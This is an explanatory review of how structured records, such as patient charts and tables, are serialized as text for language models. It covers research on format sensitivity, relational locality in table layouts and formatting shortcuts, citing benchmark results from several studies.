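# Structured records serialized as text and the shortcuts language models learn from formatting

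## What is a serialized record, and what counts as a formatting shortcut?

Serialization means writing structured data as a string of text. Hospitals, banks and software tools keep much of their data in structured form, such as rows of a table, entries in a patient's chart or replies from a database. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in one long string, so anyone who wants it to work on a table has to serialize the table first. There are many ways to do this. A survey by Fang, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Models (LLMs) on Tabular Data*, shows a one-row table (Helen, aged 47) in nine formats, from web-page code to plain sentences.

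Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025) point out in *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* that flattening a two-dimensional table into one dimension often loses structure. According to *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability* (2026), flattening also gives the text an order and a syntax that the table never had. Researchers study how far a model's answers depend on the data and how far they depend on the added order and syntax.

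### One record in four renderings

Take an invented patient whom a hospital is about to discharge. A record is one unit of structured data, here her chart entry, and it consists of named fields with values. Hers has five fields, one of them empty: there is no result for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. In JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, the record looks like this:

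```
{
  "age": 71,
  "sex": "female",
  "systolic_bp_mmhg": 152,
  "creatinine_mg_dl": 1.40,
  "lactate_mmol_l": null
}
```

As a row of a Markdown table, under its header:

```
| age | sex    | systolic_bp_mmhg | creatinine_mg_dl | lactate_mmol_l |
|-----|--------|------------------|------------------|----------------|
| 71  | female | 152              | 1.40             |                |
```

As "name: value" lines:

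```
age: 71
sex: female
systolic_bp_mmhg: 152
creatinine_mg_dl: 1.40
lactate_mmol_l: N/A
```

And as sentences:

```
The age is 71. The sex is female. The systolic blood pressure is 152 mmHg.
The creatinine is 1.40 mg/dL. The lactate is missing.
```

Each of these texts is a rendering of the record. The template is the fixed wording, punctuation and field order into which the values go. In the version written as sentences, it is mostly "The … is …", repeated. Two renderings are equivalent if a reader can recover the same record from both. These four are equivalent, although they show the empty field differently, as "null", a blank cell, "N/A" and the word "missing".

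For JSON, part of this equivalence is official. The format's internet standard, Bray (2017), *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines an object (the part in curly brackets) as an unordered collection of names and values, and treats the spacing around its punctuation as insignificant. Moving lactate to the top therefore gives the same record by definition. The health-data organisation HL7 follows the same rule in FHIR, its standard for exchanging health records. However, FHIR leaves out empty fields, so the lactate line would be omitted, and only a reader who knows which fields to expect could tell that anything is missing. FHIR also preserves trailing zeros because 1.40 conveys a precision that 1.4 does not, so a program that shortens the number changes the record slightly. The name of a format also doesn't fully determine how a record is written out. Wu and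 colleagues note that benchmarks which all use "JSON" can differ greatly in internal structure.

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks, before it reaches the model. The prompt is the whole text that the model receives. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023), which made the choice of serialization a subject of study, divides the prompt into the serialized record, produced by a function serialize(F, x) that turns field names F and values x into text, and a separate question about the record. For the invented patient, the yes-or-no question might be whether she will be back in hospital within 30 days. The model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" then serve as its scores for the two outcomes.

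A model can learn such a task from completed examples in the prompt, such as ten earlier patients with their outcomes. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights (its internal numbers). Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the task; Hegselmann and colleagues did this with as few as four labelled rows. With either method, the model can also learn a link between format and outcome if the two are correlated in the examples.

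Four measures of success recur in this research.

- Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It flatters a model when one outcome is rare: if a tenth of patients return, answering "No" every time scores 90%.
- F1 corrects for this by combining precision P (of the patients the model flagged, the share who returned) with recall R (of the patients who returned, the share it flagged), as 2PR/(P + R).
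- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who returned has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.
- Mean absolute error suits numerical answers such as length of stay. It is the average distance between prediction and truth, in days.

All four summarise a whole set of records, so they can hide the effect of format. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 patients right in JSON and 80 right in Markdown. It may have failed on the same 20 both times, or on two separate groups of 20, in which case 40 patients received a different answer because of the layout. AUC can miss even a change that affects every patient. If Markdown lowers all the scores by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but answers near the cutoff flip. These gaps are the reason for using a flip rate, the share of records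 whose answer changes between renderings.

### The invariance one would want

Write x for a record, s and s′ for two rendering functions that turn records into equivalent text, and f for the model, with the question and everything else in the prompt held fixed. The desirable property is

$$f(s(x)) = f(s'(x)).$$

Many models choose their words partly at random, so their outputs can differ between two runs on the same text. Format sensitivity is any difference beyond this between a model's outputs for two formats of the same record.

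This condition is a special case of counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define for predictors in general in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Z is information that should not influence a prediction, and X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. The paper's examples are reviews of shoes and films, where the counterfactual input is hard to obtain because nobody has the review its writer would have written in another mood. It is easier to obtain for records, where Z is the template and a few lines of code can print the same patient's data in both templates.

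Most current language models are decoders, which process tokens from left to right, and that design does not guarantee the invariance. Attention, the operation by which one token draws information from others, does not by itself depend on order. Egressy and Stühmer (2025) explain in *Set-LLM* that order enters through positional encodings, which mark each token's place, and through the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on those before it. In the JSON above, the model can therefore use the patient's age when it processes the creatinine value, but it cannot use the creatinine value when it processes the age. Swapping the two lines would reverse this.

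Removing the positional encodings would not fix this. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a decoder's first layer can recover every token's position from the mask alone. For example, if a token takes a plain average over everything up to and including itself, the marker at the start of the text makes up 1/t of that average at position t, so the model can recover t. Training may still bring a decoder close to invariance to order, but how close has to be measured. In *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, Amit (2026) trained three small decoders to choose from a list of possible actions and found that between 7 and 18% of the answers changed when the lists were shuffled.

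A method that treats the fields as an unordered set has the property for free, at least as regards order. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that a function of a set whose elements come from a countable range ignores their order exactly when it has the form

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big).$$

Here φ converts each element into numbers, and ρ turns the total into an answer. The answer does not depend on the order of the elements because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For a record, the elements have to be name–value pairs. If they were only values, the method would confuse a patient aged 71 who weighs 60 kilos with one aged 60 who weighs 71.

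In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) quantify that confusion in a toy case with three yes/no columns, where the correct answer is the value in the first column. A model given only the number of yes values can get at most 6 of the 8 possible rows right. The study also shows that some models built for tables are sensitive to column order. Mitra treats columns as a set, and reordering them left at least 99.5% of its predicted labels unchanged, with the rest attributed to rounding. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 contain positional components, and reordering the columns could change their accuracy by as much as 8 percentage points.

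### Reading failures, format sensitivity and shortcuts

A model can go wrong over formatting in ways that look alike from outside and call for different remedies.

Sometimes the layout makes a value hard to find. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (2026) describes a lookup test in which the model gets a value from one column and must return the value from another column in the same row. Wrong answers more often came from the right row but the wrong column when the table was written out row by row, and from the right column but the wrong row when the same cells were written out column by column. These are reading failures, because the text contains the answer but the model returns a neighbouring value.

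Format sensitivity is a broader term that describes behaviour without specifying its cause. If the model consistently answers "Yes" across repeated runs when the invented patient's record is in JSON, and consistently answers "No" when it is in Markdown, it is format-sensitive in her case. The cause may be a reading failure, an unfamiliar layout, or a shortcut.

A formatting shortcut occurs when a model learns to use a formatting feature as evidence for the answer. The general idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that did badly on scans from new hospitals. The system had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a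 metal token in the image, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

The same thing can happen with text. Suppose hospital A exports its records as JSON and 30% of its patients return, while hospital B exports "name: value" lines and 10% return. A model trained on both can reduce its errors by raising its score whenever a record contains a curly bracket. Testing on held-out records from the same two hospitals will not reveal this shortcut, because the bracket still predicts the outcome in those records. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network trained to tell stars from moons. Shape, size and position all gave the right answers on ordinary test images, and only images in which these features pointed to different answers showed that the network had relied on position. In the hospital example, the shortcut might show up when hospital B switches to software that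 exports JSON and its patients' scores rise, even though the patients themselves are no different.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, states the structure formally. In training, the task T and an irrelevant visual cue Z are statistically dependent, so each helps predict the other. The robot sees task A with cue A and task B with cue B. The test swaps the cues, and a robot that has learned the shortcut performs the task that the cue accompanied in training. The equivalent test for records puts a typical hospital A patient into hospital B's template, and a typical hospital B patient into hospital A's.

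So neither a reading failure nor format sensitivity proves a shortcut. A model that loses its place in a wide table would do so even if layout and outcome had never been linked. An unfamiliar format can also lower accuracy by itself. In *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026), a system called GRAB lost accuracy when the table format changed only at test time, and recovered most of it when training used the new format as well. Nothing in that experiment suggests that the format was associated with a particular answer. If a model has learned a shortcut, the formatting feature should shift its answers specifically towards the outcome that accompanied that feature in the examples.

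Stable answers rule out a shortcut only if the test varied the feature that the shortcut relies on. A model that relies heavily on the number of empty fields could still give identical answers in JSON and Markdown, because both formats show which fields are empty.

What counts as irrelevant is also a matter of judgement. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide, case by case, whether a dependence is spurious. A template used only in intensive care reveals that the patient was there, which a doctor would want to know. It is probably better to record the ward in its own field, where the information survives a change of software.

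### Where the cues sit

The invented record offers a model several features to latch on to besides its values:

- template artefacts, meaning traces of the template or the software that filled it, such as curly brackets, vertical bars or an export heading;
- field order, for example whether blood pressure comes before or after the laboratory results;
- field names, where one system prints "creatinine_mg_dl" and another "CREAT";
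- length, which grows with every test and visit that the template writes out;
- placeholders for missing values ("null", "N/A", a blank), or the silent omission that FHIR requires, which turns a gap into a shorter text.

Length and placeholders are hard to classify because a missing value may be real evidence. If doctors order a lactate test mainly for patients who look very ill, the lack of a test is weak evidence that a patient is less ill. This is called informative missingness. A model that lowers its risk estimate because there was no test is using the record's content, but it is relying on formatting if it treats "N/A" differently from "null".

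Field names are also awkward because they are often part of the meaning. Hegselmann and colleagues tested serializations with the names removed, and others with the names shuffled so that each value had the wrong name. Both did poorly when the model had few or no labelled examples, and both caught up with more training. Shuffled names made a difference only up to 16 examples. With so few examples, the model relied on associations it had already learned for words like "education" or "age". Changing "systolic_bp_mmhg" to "systolic blood pressure (mmHg)" is therefore a fair test of formatting, but changing it to "x3" removes information, so a drop in accuracy afterwards is not evidence of a shortcut.

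## Does the layout of a table change what a model can read from it?

The simplest questions about a table have one of its cells as their answer, so a wrong answer means the model failed either to find the value or to report it correctly. Researchers have used these lookup questions to compare formats since 2023, at first mainly to find the best one.

### The early search for a best format

Sui, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven simple tasks, such as counting a table's rows or finding the cell at a given position. Microsoft's summary of the work, *Improving LLM understanding of structured data and exploring advanced prompting methods*, reports that the models did 6.76% better when tables were written in HTML than when commas or tabs separated the values. The best overall accuracy across the seven tasks was only 65.43%.

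Singha, Cambronero and colleagues (2023), in *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks*, ran a similar comparison of eight formats on GPT-3 and got a different ranking. HTML came sixth or seventh overall, depending on its spacing, and Markdown came last. The winner was a piece of Python code that builds the table one column at a time. The ranking also changed with the question, as these accuracies (in %) for four of the formats show:

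| Format | Which column holds this value? | Which row holds this value? | What is at this row and column? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 79.8 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| JSON | 65.0 | 78.9 | 71.4 |
| List of rows | 62.6 | 87.4 | 56.6 |
| Markdown | 61.4 | 73.3 | 48.7 |

The comparison wasn't entirely even, because GPT-3 could take only about 4,000 tokens and HTML is so wordy that up to half as many rows fitted into the prompt. If anything, shorter tables should have helped HTML, so its poor score on rows is more striking.

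A side experiment by Singha and colleagues suggests a possible explanation. When they shuffled the rows, GPT-3's score for finding the row that holds a value fell by 45 points with the Python code and by less than 7 with JSON. JSON prints each row's number beside the row, whereas the Python code puts each column in a separate list. GPT-3 may have been counting positions in the lists, which no longer gives the right row number once the rows are shuffled.

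### Relational locality

Two formats differ in many ways at once, so a ranking doesn't explain much. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, concentrated on whether the text goes through the table by rows or by columns. Take three invented patients. In row-major text, their table looks like this:

```
Column order: patient, age, systolic_bp, creatinine
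P1, 71, 152, 1.40
P2, 58, 131, 0.90
P3, 64, 118, 1.10
```

In column-major text, with each field name beside its values, it looks like this:

```
patient: P1, P2, P3
age: 71, 58, 64
systolic_bp: 152, 131, 118
creatinine: 1.40, 0.90, 1.10
```

Suppose a model is asked for P2's creatinine. In the row-major version, "P2" and "0.90" share a short line, but the model has to use the top line to find that creatinine comes fourth. In the column-major version, "creatinine" is next to its values, but the model has to match them to patients by position, taking the second value because P2 is the second patient.

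Row-major text keeps the cells of each row together, so a model has to use position to work out which cells share a column. Column-major text does the reverse. Ma and colleagues call keeping related cells together "relational locality" and hypothesize that it helps a model recover the relation more reliably. If so, models should read row-major text less reliably as columns are added, and column-major text less reliably as rows are added.

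To test this, they generated tables of 256 cells in five shapes, from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns, with 300 tables per shape. Every cell in a table held a different value. Three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards, answered one question per table in both layouts. The table below gives column-major accuracy minus row-major accuracy, in percentage points:

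| Model | 64 rows × 4 columns | 16 × 16 | 4 rows × 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

Row-major text worked much better on the tallest tables and much worse on the widest. Each pair of prompts contained the same cells and the same question, so the layout must have caused the difference.

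Most of the wrong answers were real cells from the table, and they followed the row-and-column pattern described earlier. On the widest tables in row-major text, Qwen2.5-Coder picked a cell from the correct row 69% of the time and from the correct column 4% of the time. A random pick would land in the correct row 25% of the time and in the correct column 1.6% of the time. On the tallest tables in column-major text, the model picked from the correct column 77% of the time and from the correct row 7% of the time.

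In a further experiment with 16 table shapes, average accuracy was nearly the same for row-major text (34.0%) and column-major text (36.4%). A benchmark that reported only these averages could easily miss the effect of layout, which depended on the table's shape. With 4 rows and 32 columns, accuracy was 58% for column-major text and 8% for row-major text. With 32 rows and 4 columns, it was 21% for column-major text and 52% for row-major text. When the column-major text listed all the field names at the top instead of beside their values, average accuracy dropped to 6%.

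JSON usually repeats the field name beside every value and keeps each row together, so each value is close to both its field name and the rest of its row. The repetition makes the text longer. Consistent with this trade-off, *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON with repeated headers did better on lookup than Markdown or LaTeX (a typesetting language for scientific papers), but worse on calculations that go through several rows in order.

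Ma and colleagues also tested this outside tables. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder lists of labelled items, such as "Red=apple" and "Blue=apple", and asked which value two of the four groups shared. With 8 values per group, accuracy was 36% when each group's items stood together and 24% when the groups were fully interleaved. With 16 values per group, the figures were 33% and 11%. Every item carried its own label, so the model didn't have to count positions to know which group an item belonged to, and scattering related items therefore seems to lower accuracy by itself.

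This is good evidence for a narrow claim. The tables were synthetic and never repeated a value, whereas real tables often do. All the models were small, and only one was given the grouping test. Ma and colleagues did not identify a mechanism inside the models that would explain the pattern. They recommend using a database query, where possible, for exact retrieval from real tables.

### Tables partly rewritten as sentences

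Database queries also depend on layout, and much more strictly. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) introduces RePairTQA, a benchmark that pairs each question with two versions of its data. One version has ordinary columns. The other replaces descriptive columns with a single free-text column. GPT-4o chose which columns to replace and wrote sentence templates for them, which the researchers lightly corrected, and a program filled in the values. For example, a supplier's name and account balance might become "Acme has a balance of $4,000".

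The benchmark has 1,628 questions, which range from simple lookups to calculations across several tables. Zhang and colleagues compared language models that read the tables directly, systems that translate the question into SQL (the standard language for database queries), and hybrids that do some of each. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct, and agreed with a human judge on 96 of 100 sampled cases. The average accuracies, in %, were:

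| Method | How it answers | Ordinary columns | Partly sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | reads directly | 45.4 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | reads directly | 52.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | reads directly | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| LLM-NL2SQL | writes SQL | 69.1 | 38.7 |
| XiYan | writes SQL | 69.6 | 24.1 |
| H-STAR | hybrid | 49.5 | 47.1 |
| Weaver | hybrid | 62.2 | 57.7 |

The SQL systems scored highest on ordinary tables but lost 30 to 45 points on the rewritten ones. A query that selects the account-balance column fails if that column no longer exists, even though the balance still appears in a sentence, so the drop has little to do with how well a model reads.

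The models that read directly lost 1 to 3 points on average, and the effect nearly vanished on easy lookups. On the 95 lookup questions about short tables with clear column names, the rewriting raised GPT-4o's score by 1 point and Qwen3-235B's by 4, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4. One question is worth about a point, so these are differences of one to four questions. Length had a much larger effect: on lookups in tables of 100 rows or more, GPT-4o fell from 89% to 54% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93% to 61%, with ordinary columns in both cases. Medication lists and the JSON replies of software tools can easily grow to that size.

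In tests by Zhang and colleagues, all four models that read directly scored 6 to 10 points lower on lookups in web tables with incomplete column names when the tables were turned into sentences. This conflicts with their suggestion that the extra clues in a sentence's wording often help language models when column names are poor.

GPT-4o's accuracy also fell with table width, from 53% on ordinary tables with up to five columns to 28% on those with more than twenty. Relational locality predicts a drop like this for Markdown, the row-by-row format the prompts seem to have used. But the questions about wide tables may simply be harder, and only a test on column-major versions of the same tables could separate the two explanations. The rewriting also changes more than the format, because it replaces the original column names with GPT-4o's phrasing.

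### Scores of more recent models

Large models now handle the common formats about equally well on simple lookup. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same 1,089 synthetic tables in six formats. Average accuracy on lookup questions was between 83.0% and 84.3% in five of the formats, among them CSV (plain text with commas between the values), HTML and Markdown, and 78.8% in the sixth, LaTeX.

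Most of LaTeX's deficit comes from one model, Qwen3-235B. Over all question types, it scored about 15 points lower with LaTeX than with LTEM, the paper's own extension of Markdown. GPT-5 scored less than 1 point lower, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant difference.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also had similar average scores with LaTeX and LTEM, but some of its answers changed. Of roughly 13,000 paired attempts, 253 were right only in LaTeX and 275 only in LTEM, so about 4% changed between right and wrong. Some of these changes would also occur between two runs in the same format, since the models ran at their default randomness settings.

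Part of the remaining gap comes from how models write their answers. In LaTeX, 2.7% of responses were invalid, mostly because of formatting and parsing failures, compared with at most 0.15% in the other formats. When Kim and colleagues compared only the numbers in the answers, LaTeX scored 93.3% and the other formats scored between 94.0% and 94.6%.

In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with 700 questions on tables in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown. The questions include lookups and harder tasks such as counting and arithmetic. The open model Qwen3-30B scored 51.1% in HTML and 46.6% in Markdown when its response had to match the correct answer exactly. It scored 61.4% in HTML and 62.6% in Markdown when its response only had to contain the correct answer. The model found the answer about equally often in both formats, but in Markdown it more often added extra words,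 which exact matching rejected.

For the strongest models in that study, the format made almost no difference even under strict scoring. GPT-5.2 scored between 57.3% and 58.0% and Gemini 3 Flash between 65.0% and 65.7%, a spread of five questions in each case. (These levels say little about the models' general ability, because Ahsan and colleagues filled half the set with questions that these same two models often got wrong when they saw the tables as images.)

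Larger differences remain on harder tasks, but no format is best for every task and model. On HiTab, a set of real tables with merged cells and layered headings, Kim and colleagues found that LaTeX rose from last place to second and CSV fell to last. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), where agents search a large set of documents before they answer, every GPT model did at least as well with HTML tables as with Markdown, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown. *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of telecommunications tables, found that HTML was best for most models and Markdown was marginally better for the Llama family, perhaps because of their training data. *Notation Matters* (2026) cites a test by McMillan in which 11 models wrote SQL queries from four formats. The format had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but individual models' accuracy changed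 by between −7.7% and +2.7%.

### Why these errors are not yet shortcuts

Ma and colleagues' experiment gave the models no chance to learn a shortcut from format to answer. The models received no further training or worked examples, and each correct value appeared once in row-major text and once in column-major text. Their errors also look like failed searches, since they tended to return another cell from the correct row or column.

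Putting field names beside their values, shrinking the table or running a query can make a value easier to find, but none of these would stop a model from treating a curly bracket as a sign of illness. Reading failures are also easier to distinguish from shortcuts in lookup tasks than in prediction tasks. When a model predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days, no cell contains the answer, so a wrong "Yes" can't be traced to a specific row or column.

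## Do predictions change when the same data are written differently?

To predict an outcome, a model has to weigh several fields against one another, often using what it learned about the subject in training. The way a record is written could therefore change the prediction even if the model can easily find the values.

### TabLLM and its scrambled tables

The TabLLM study by Hegselmann and colleagues was an early and broad test of how the format of a record affects predictions. It used T0, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and nine public datasets on subjects such as income, credit and heart disease. Without any training examples, T0 did better when the records were written as sentences ("The age is 42.") than as plain lists of names and values, perhaps because sentences look more like its training text. Eight labelled examples removed the difference. On a set of health-insurance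 claims, lists gave slightly better results.

They also had three language models write the records out as prose. None of these versions did as well as a fixed template, even with many training examples. The models left out some fields and made up others. GPT-3, for example, added "this car is a good choice" to some car records. Because these texts don't contain the same information as the records, their poor results are weak evidence about the effect of format.

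Besides shuffling the column names, Hegselmann and colleagues swapped the values within each column by a fixed rule. For example, every "Master" might become "12th grade" and every "12th grade" something else. In numeric columns, they swapped ten ranges of values. This would do little harm to a learner with no prior knowledge, because the swapped values still separate the same groups of people. T0's performance dropped even more than with shuffled column names when it had few or no examples, but it dropped little when T0 had 256.

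This shows that T0 could learn from almost any consistent format. But each version of T0 was tested in the format it was trained on, so the results don't show whether a model trained on one format gives the same answers in another. The results are also average AUCs, which can stay the same while individual patients' scores change.

### Five changes to invented data

Scrambling names or values removes meaning, so it tests more than format. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, avoided this problem by inventing data in which the names never meant anything. Each record has ten numbers, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise:

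$$Y = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \beta_i X_i + \varepsilon$$

The weights β lie between 0 and 1 and are the same for every record. The noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.1. In one version of the data, the ten numbers follow a normal distribution, and in the other they follow an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones.

The main model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It was either given 10, 20 or 500 solved examples in the prompt or fine-tuned on 4,000, and then predicted the target for 1,000 new records. On the exponential data, always guessing the average gives a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.59. GPT-4o-mini's MAE was 0.87 with ten examples and 0.13 after fine-tuning. Linear regression, the ideal method for these data, reached 0.08, about as low as the noise allows.

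Liu and colleagues then made five changes that should not matter:

- Variable names: "X0", "X1" and so on became "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on.
- Variable order: they shuffled the ten variables, in the same way for every record.
- Digits: they rounded the numbers from 15 decimal places to 10.
- Format: they replaced sentences of the form "A data point has X0 …" with JSON.
- Row order: they reversed the examples in the prompt. For fine-tuning, they used a different random seed, which changes the order of the training records.

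They measured the effect of each change as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{|\text{MAE}_\text{base} - \text{MAE}_\text{change}|}{\text{MAE}_\text{base}} \times 100\%.$$

These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on the normal data, in % and rounded to one decimal place:

| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 26.1 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 2.2 |
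| Row order | 34.0 | 25.9 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Format | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 23.8 |
| Variable order | 3.5 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| Digits | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Renaming the variables in the exponential data had the largest effect in the study, 82.06% with 10 examples in the prompt. The effect fell to 39.68% with 20 examples, 5.76% with 500 and 2.39% after fine-tuning. But on the normal data, the effect of renaming stayed between 26% and 30% regardless of how many examples the prompt contained.

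With ten examples from the exponential data in their original order, the model's MAE was 0.8749. Reversing the order raised it to 1.4803, an increase of about 69%. Guessing the average gives an MAE of 1.5869, so the reversal removed about 85% of the model's advantage over that guess.

The formula takes an absolute value, so a high sensitivity could mean that the error fell. For the 82% result, the MAE after renaming must have been either about 0.16 or about 1.59. An error of 0.16 would nearly match the fine-tuned model's, which seems implausible with only ten examples, so renaming probably left GPT-4o-mini no more accurate than guessing.

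Percentages can also be misleading when the starting error is small. Switching to JSON changed the fine-tuned model's error by 23.78%, but only by about 0.03 in absolute terms. With ten examples in the prompt, the same switch changed the error by 5.70%, or about 0.05.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the examples were "not in any particular order". On the exponential data, this reduced the effect of reversing the examples from 69% to 44% with 10 examples and from 32% to 15% with 20. With 500 examples, it raised the effect from 2% to 6%. They call the instruction clearly ineffective, which seems too harsh for the short prompts, but it didn't solve the problem.

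### Changes that an average error hides

Like accuracy, the MAE can stay the same while individual predictions change. Suppose two patients will each spend 5 days in hospital. In one format, a model predicts 4 days for the first and 7 for the second. In another format, it predicts 7 and 4. The MAE is 1.5 days both times, so the sensitivity is 0%, even though each prediction changed by 3 days.

The change in MAE is in fact only a lower bound. If ŷ and ŷ′ are the predictions for a record before and after the change, then

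$$|\text{MAE}_\text{base} - \text{MAE}_\text{change}| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}'_i|,$$

because moving a prediction by some amount can't change its error by more than that amount. When Liu and colleagues reversed the ten examples, the average prediction must therefore have moved by at least 0.6. It may have moved by much more.

Liu and colleagues set GPT-4o-mini to choose its most probable token every time, but a hosted model can still give slightly different answers to the same prompt. To account for this variation, they ran the original prompts twice. For each of the 1,000 test records, they compared the difference between the two identical runs with the difference between the original and altered runs. Altering the prompts changed predictions significantly more than repeating them did in all but two settings, at a threshold of p < 0.001. Both exceptions involved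 the fine-tuned model on normal data, one with new names (p = 0.036) and one with fewer digits (p = 0.064).

This control meets the definition of format sensitivity even though the average error barely changed. With 20 examples on the normal data, shuffling the variables changed the MAE by just 0.08%, but the individual predictions moved more than they did between identical runs, and the difference was statistically significant. The extra movement may still be small, because with 1,000 pairs even a small difference can be significant.

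### Position in the prompt

The 82% figure doesn't hold for every model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test on the exponential data with Llama-3-8B-instruct, an open model from Meta, renaming the variables changed its error by 2.82% with ten examples and 0.80% with 20. Changing the order of the variables had the largest effect, 9.75%. Repeat runs of this model gave identical predictions, so these differences didn't come from random variation between runs. The comparison between the two models isn't exact, because Llama received its examples as completed chat exchanges, whereas GPT-4o-mini received them in a single block of text.

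Because Llama's weights are public, Liu and colleagues could look at its attention scores, which measure how strongly one token draws on another. For each example k in the prompt, they added up the attention from the tokens of the predicted number, O, to the tokens of the example, P<sub>k</sub>, and divided by the length of the prediction:

$$\text{RowAttn}(k) = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\sum_{p \in P_k} \text{Attn}(o, p)$$

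Attention followed a U-shape, with the first and last examples getting more than those in the middle. Within each example, the first and last variables also got more attention than the others. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the variables, the extra attention went to whichever variables were now first and last.

This pattern of attention over positions could explain why order matters, even though a variable's weight in the sum doesn't depend on its place in the text. But the evidence is only correlational, because Liu and colleagues didn't change the attention scores to see whether the predictions would change too. The pattern also doesn't obviously explain why new names had such a large effect on GPT-4o-mini.

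Liu and colleagues also tested TabPFN, a model built for tables, whose designers tried to make the order of rows and columns irrelevant. TabPFN takes no variable names and no text format, so only three of the five changes applied. Over 100 newly generated datasets, these changes moved its error by between 0.20% and 3.04% on average. Changing the column order had the largest effects. They compare this to a calculator whose sums depend on the order of the numbers, and argue that even small differences are a defect. For most practical purposes, though, a change of 1 or 2% in the average error is a much smaller problem than a change of 69%.

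### Studies in which format mattered little

In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of format with the effects of other features of the prompt. Their benchmark, TabLens, consists of yes-or-no prediction tasks. They gave five models, including GPT-4o-mini, each record in five formats: a "name = value" list, a Markdown table, an HTML table, and versions of the list and the Markdown table with the column names hidden.

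They ranked the five formats by AUC for each model on 32 real datasets, without giving any examples. The best format was Markdown or HTML, depending on the model, and it came on average only 1.0 to 1.5 places above the worst. The information in the prompt mattered more. In a separate test on 24 of the datasets, Grushina and colleagues either showed or hid the real column names, and either included or left out a description of the task. Average AUCs for three of the models were:

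| Prompt contains | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.625 | 0.596 | 0.606 |
| Column names only | 0.682 | 0.678 | 0.653 |
| Task description only | 0.641 | 0.660 | 0.608 |
| Both | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.640 |

For the four larger models, names and description together added 0.10 to 0.14. Giving GPT-4o-mini 64 examples raised its average from 0.725 to 0.792. Grushina and colleagues report that the differences between formats were consistently smaller than these gains, and conclude that format is secondary.

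That is good advice for someone who wants the best average score, but weak evidence that individual predictions are stable. Hiding the column names removes information, so the ranked formats aren't all equivalent. The scoring could also hide a serious change, because Grushina and colleagues replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC, reasoning that one could reverse the model's decisions. If a model ranked the patients correctly with one format and exactly backwards with another, both formats would get the same score. Complete reversals are unlikely, but smaller ones could easily go unnoticed on hard datasets, where the AUC is close to 0.5.

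Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, asked whether format explains why language models often do worse than much older methods. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, a large Anthropic model from February 2026. The model received the whole training table and the test records as comma-separated text in one message, and it couldn't run code.

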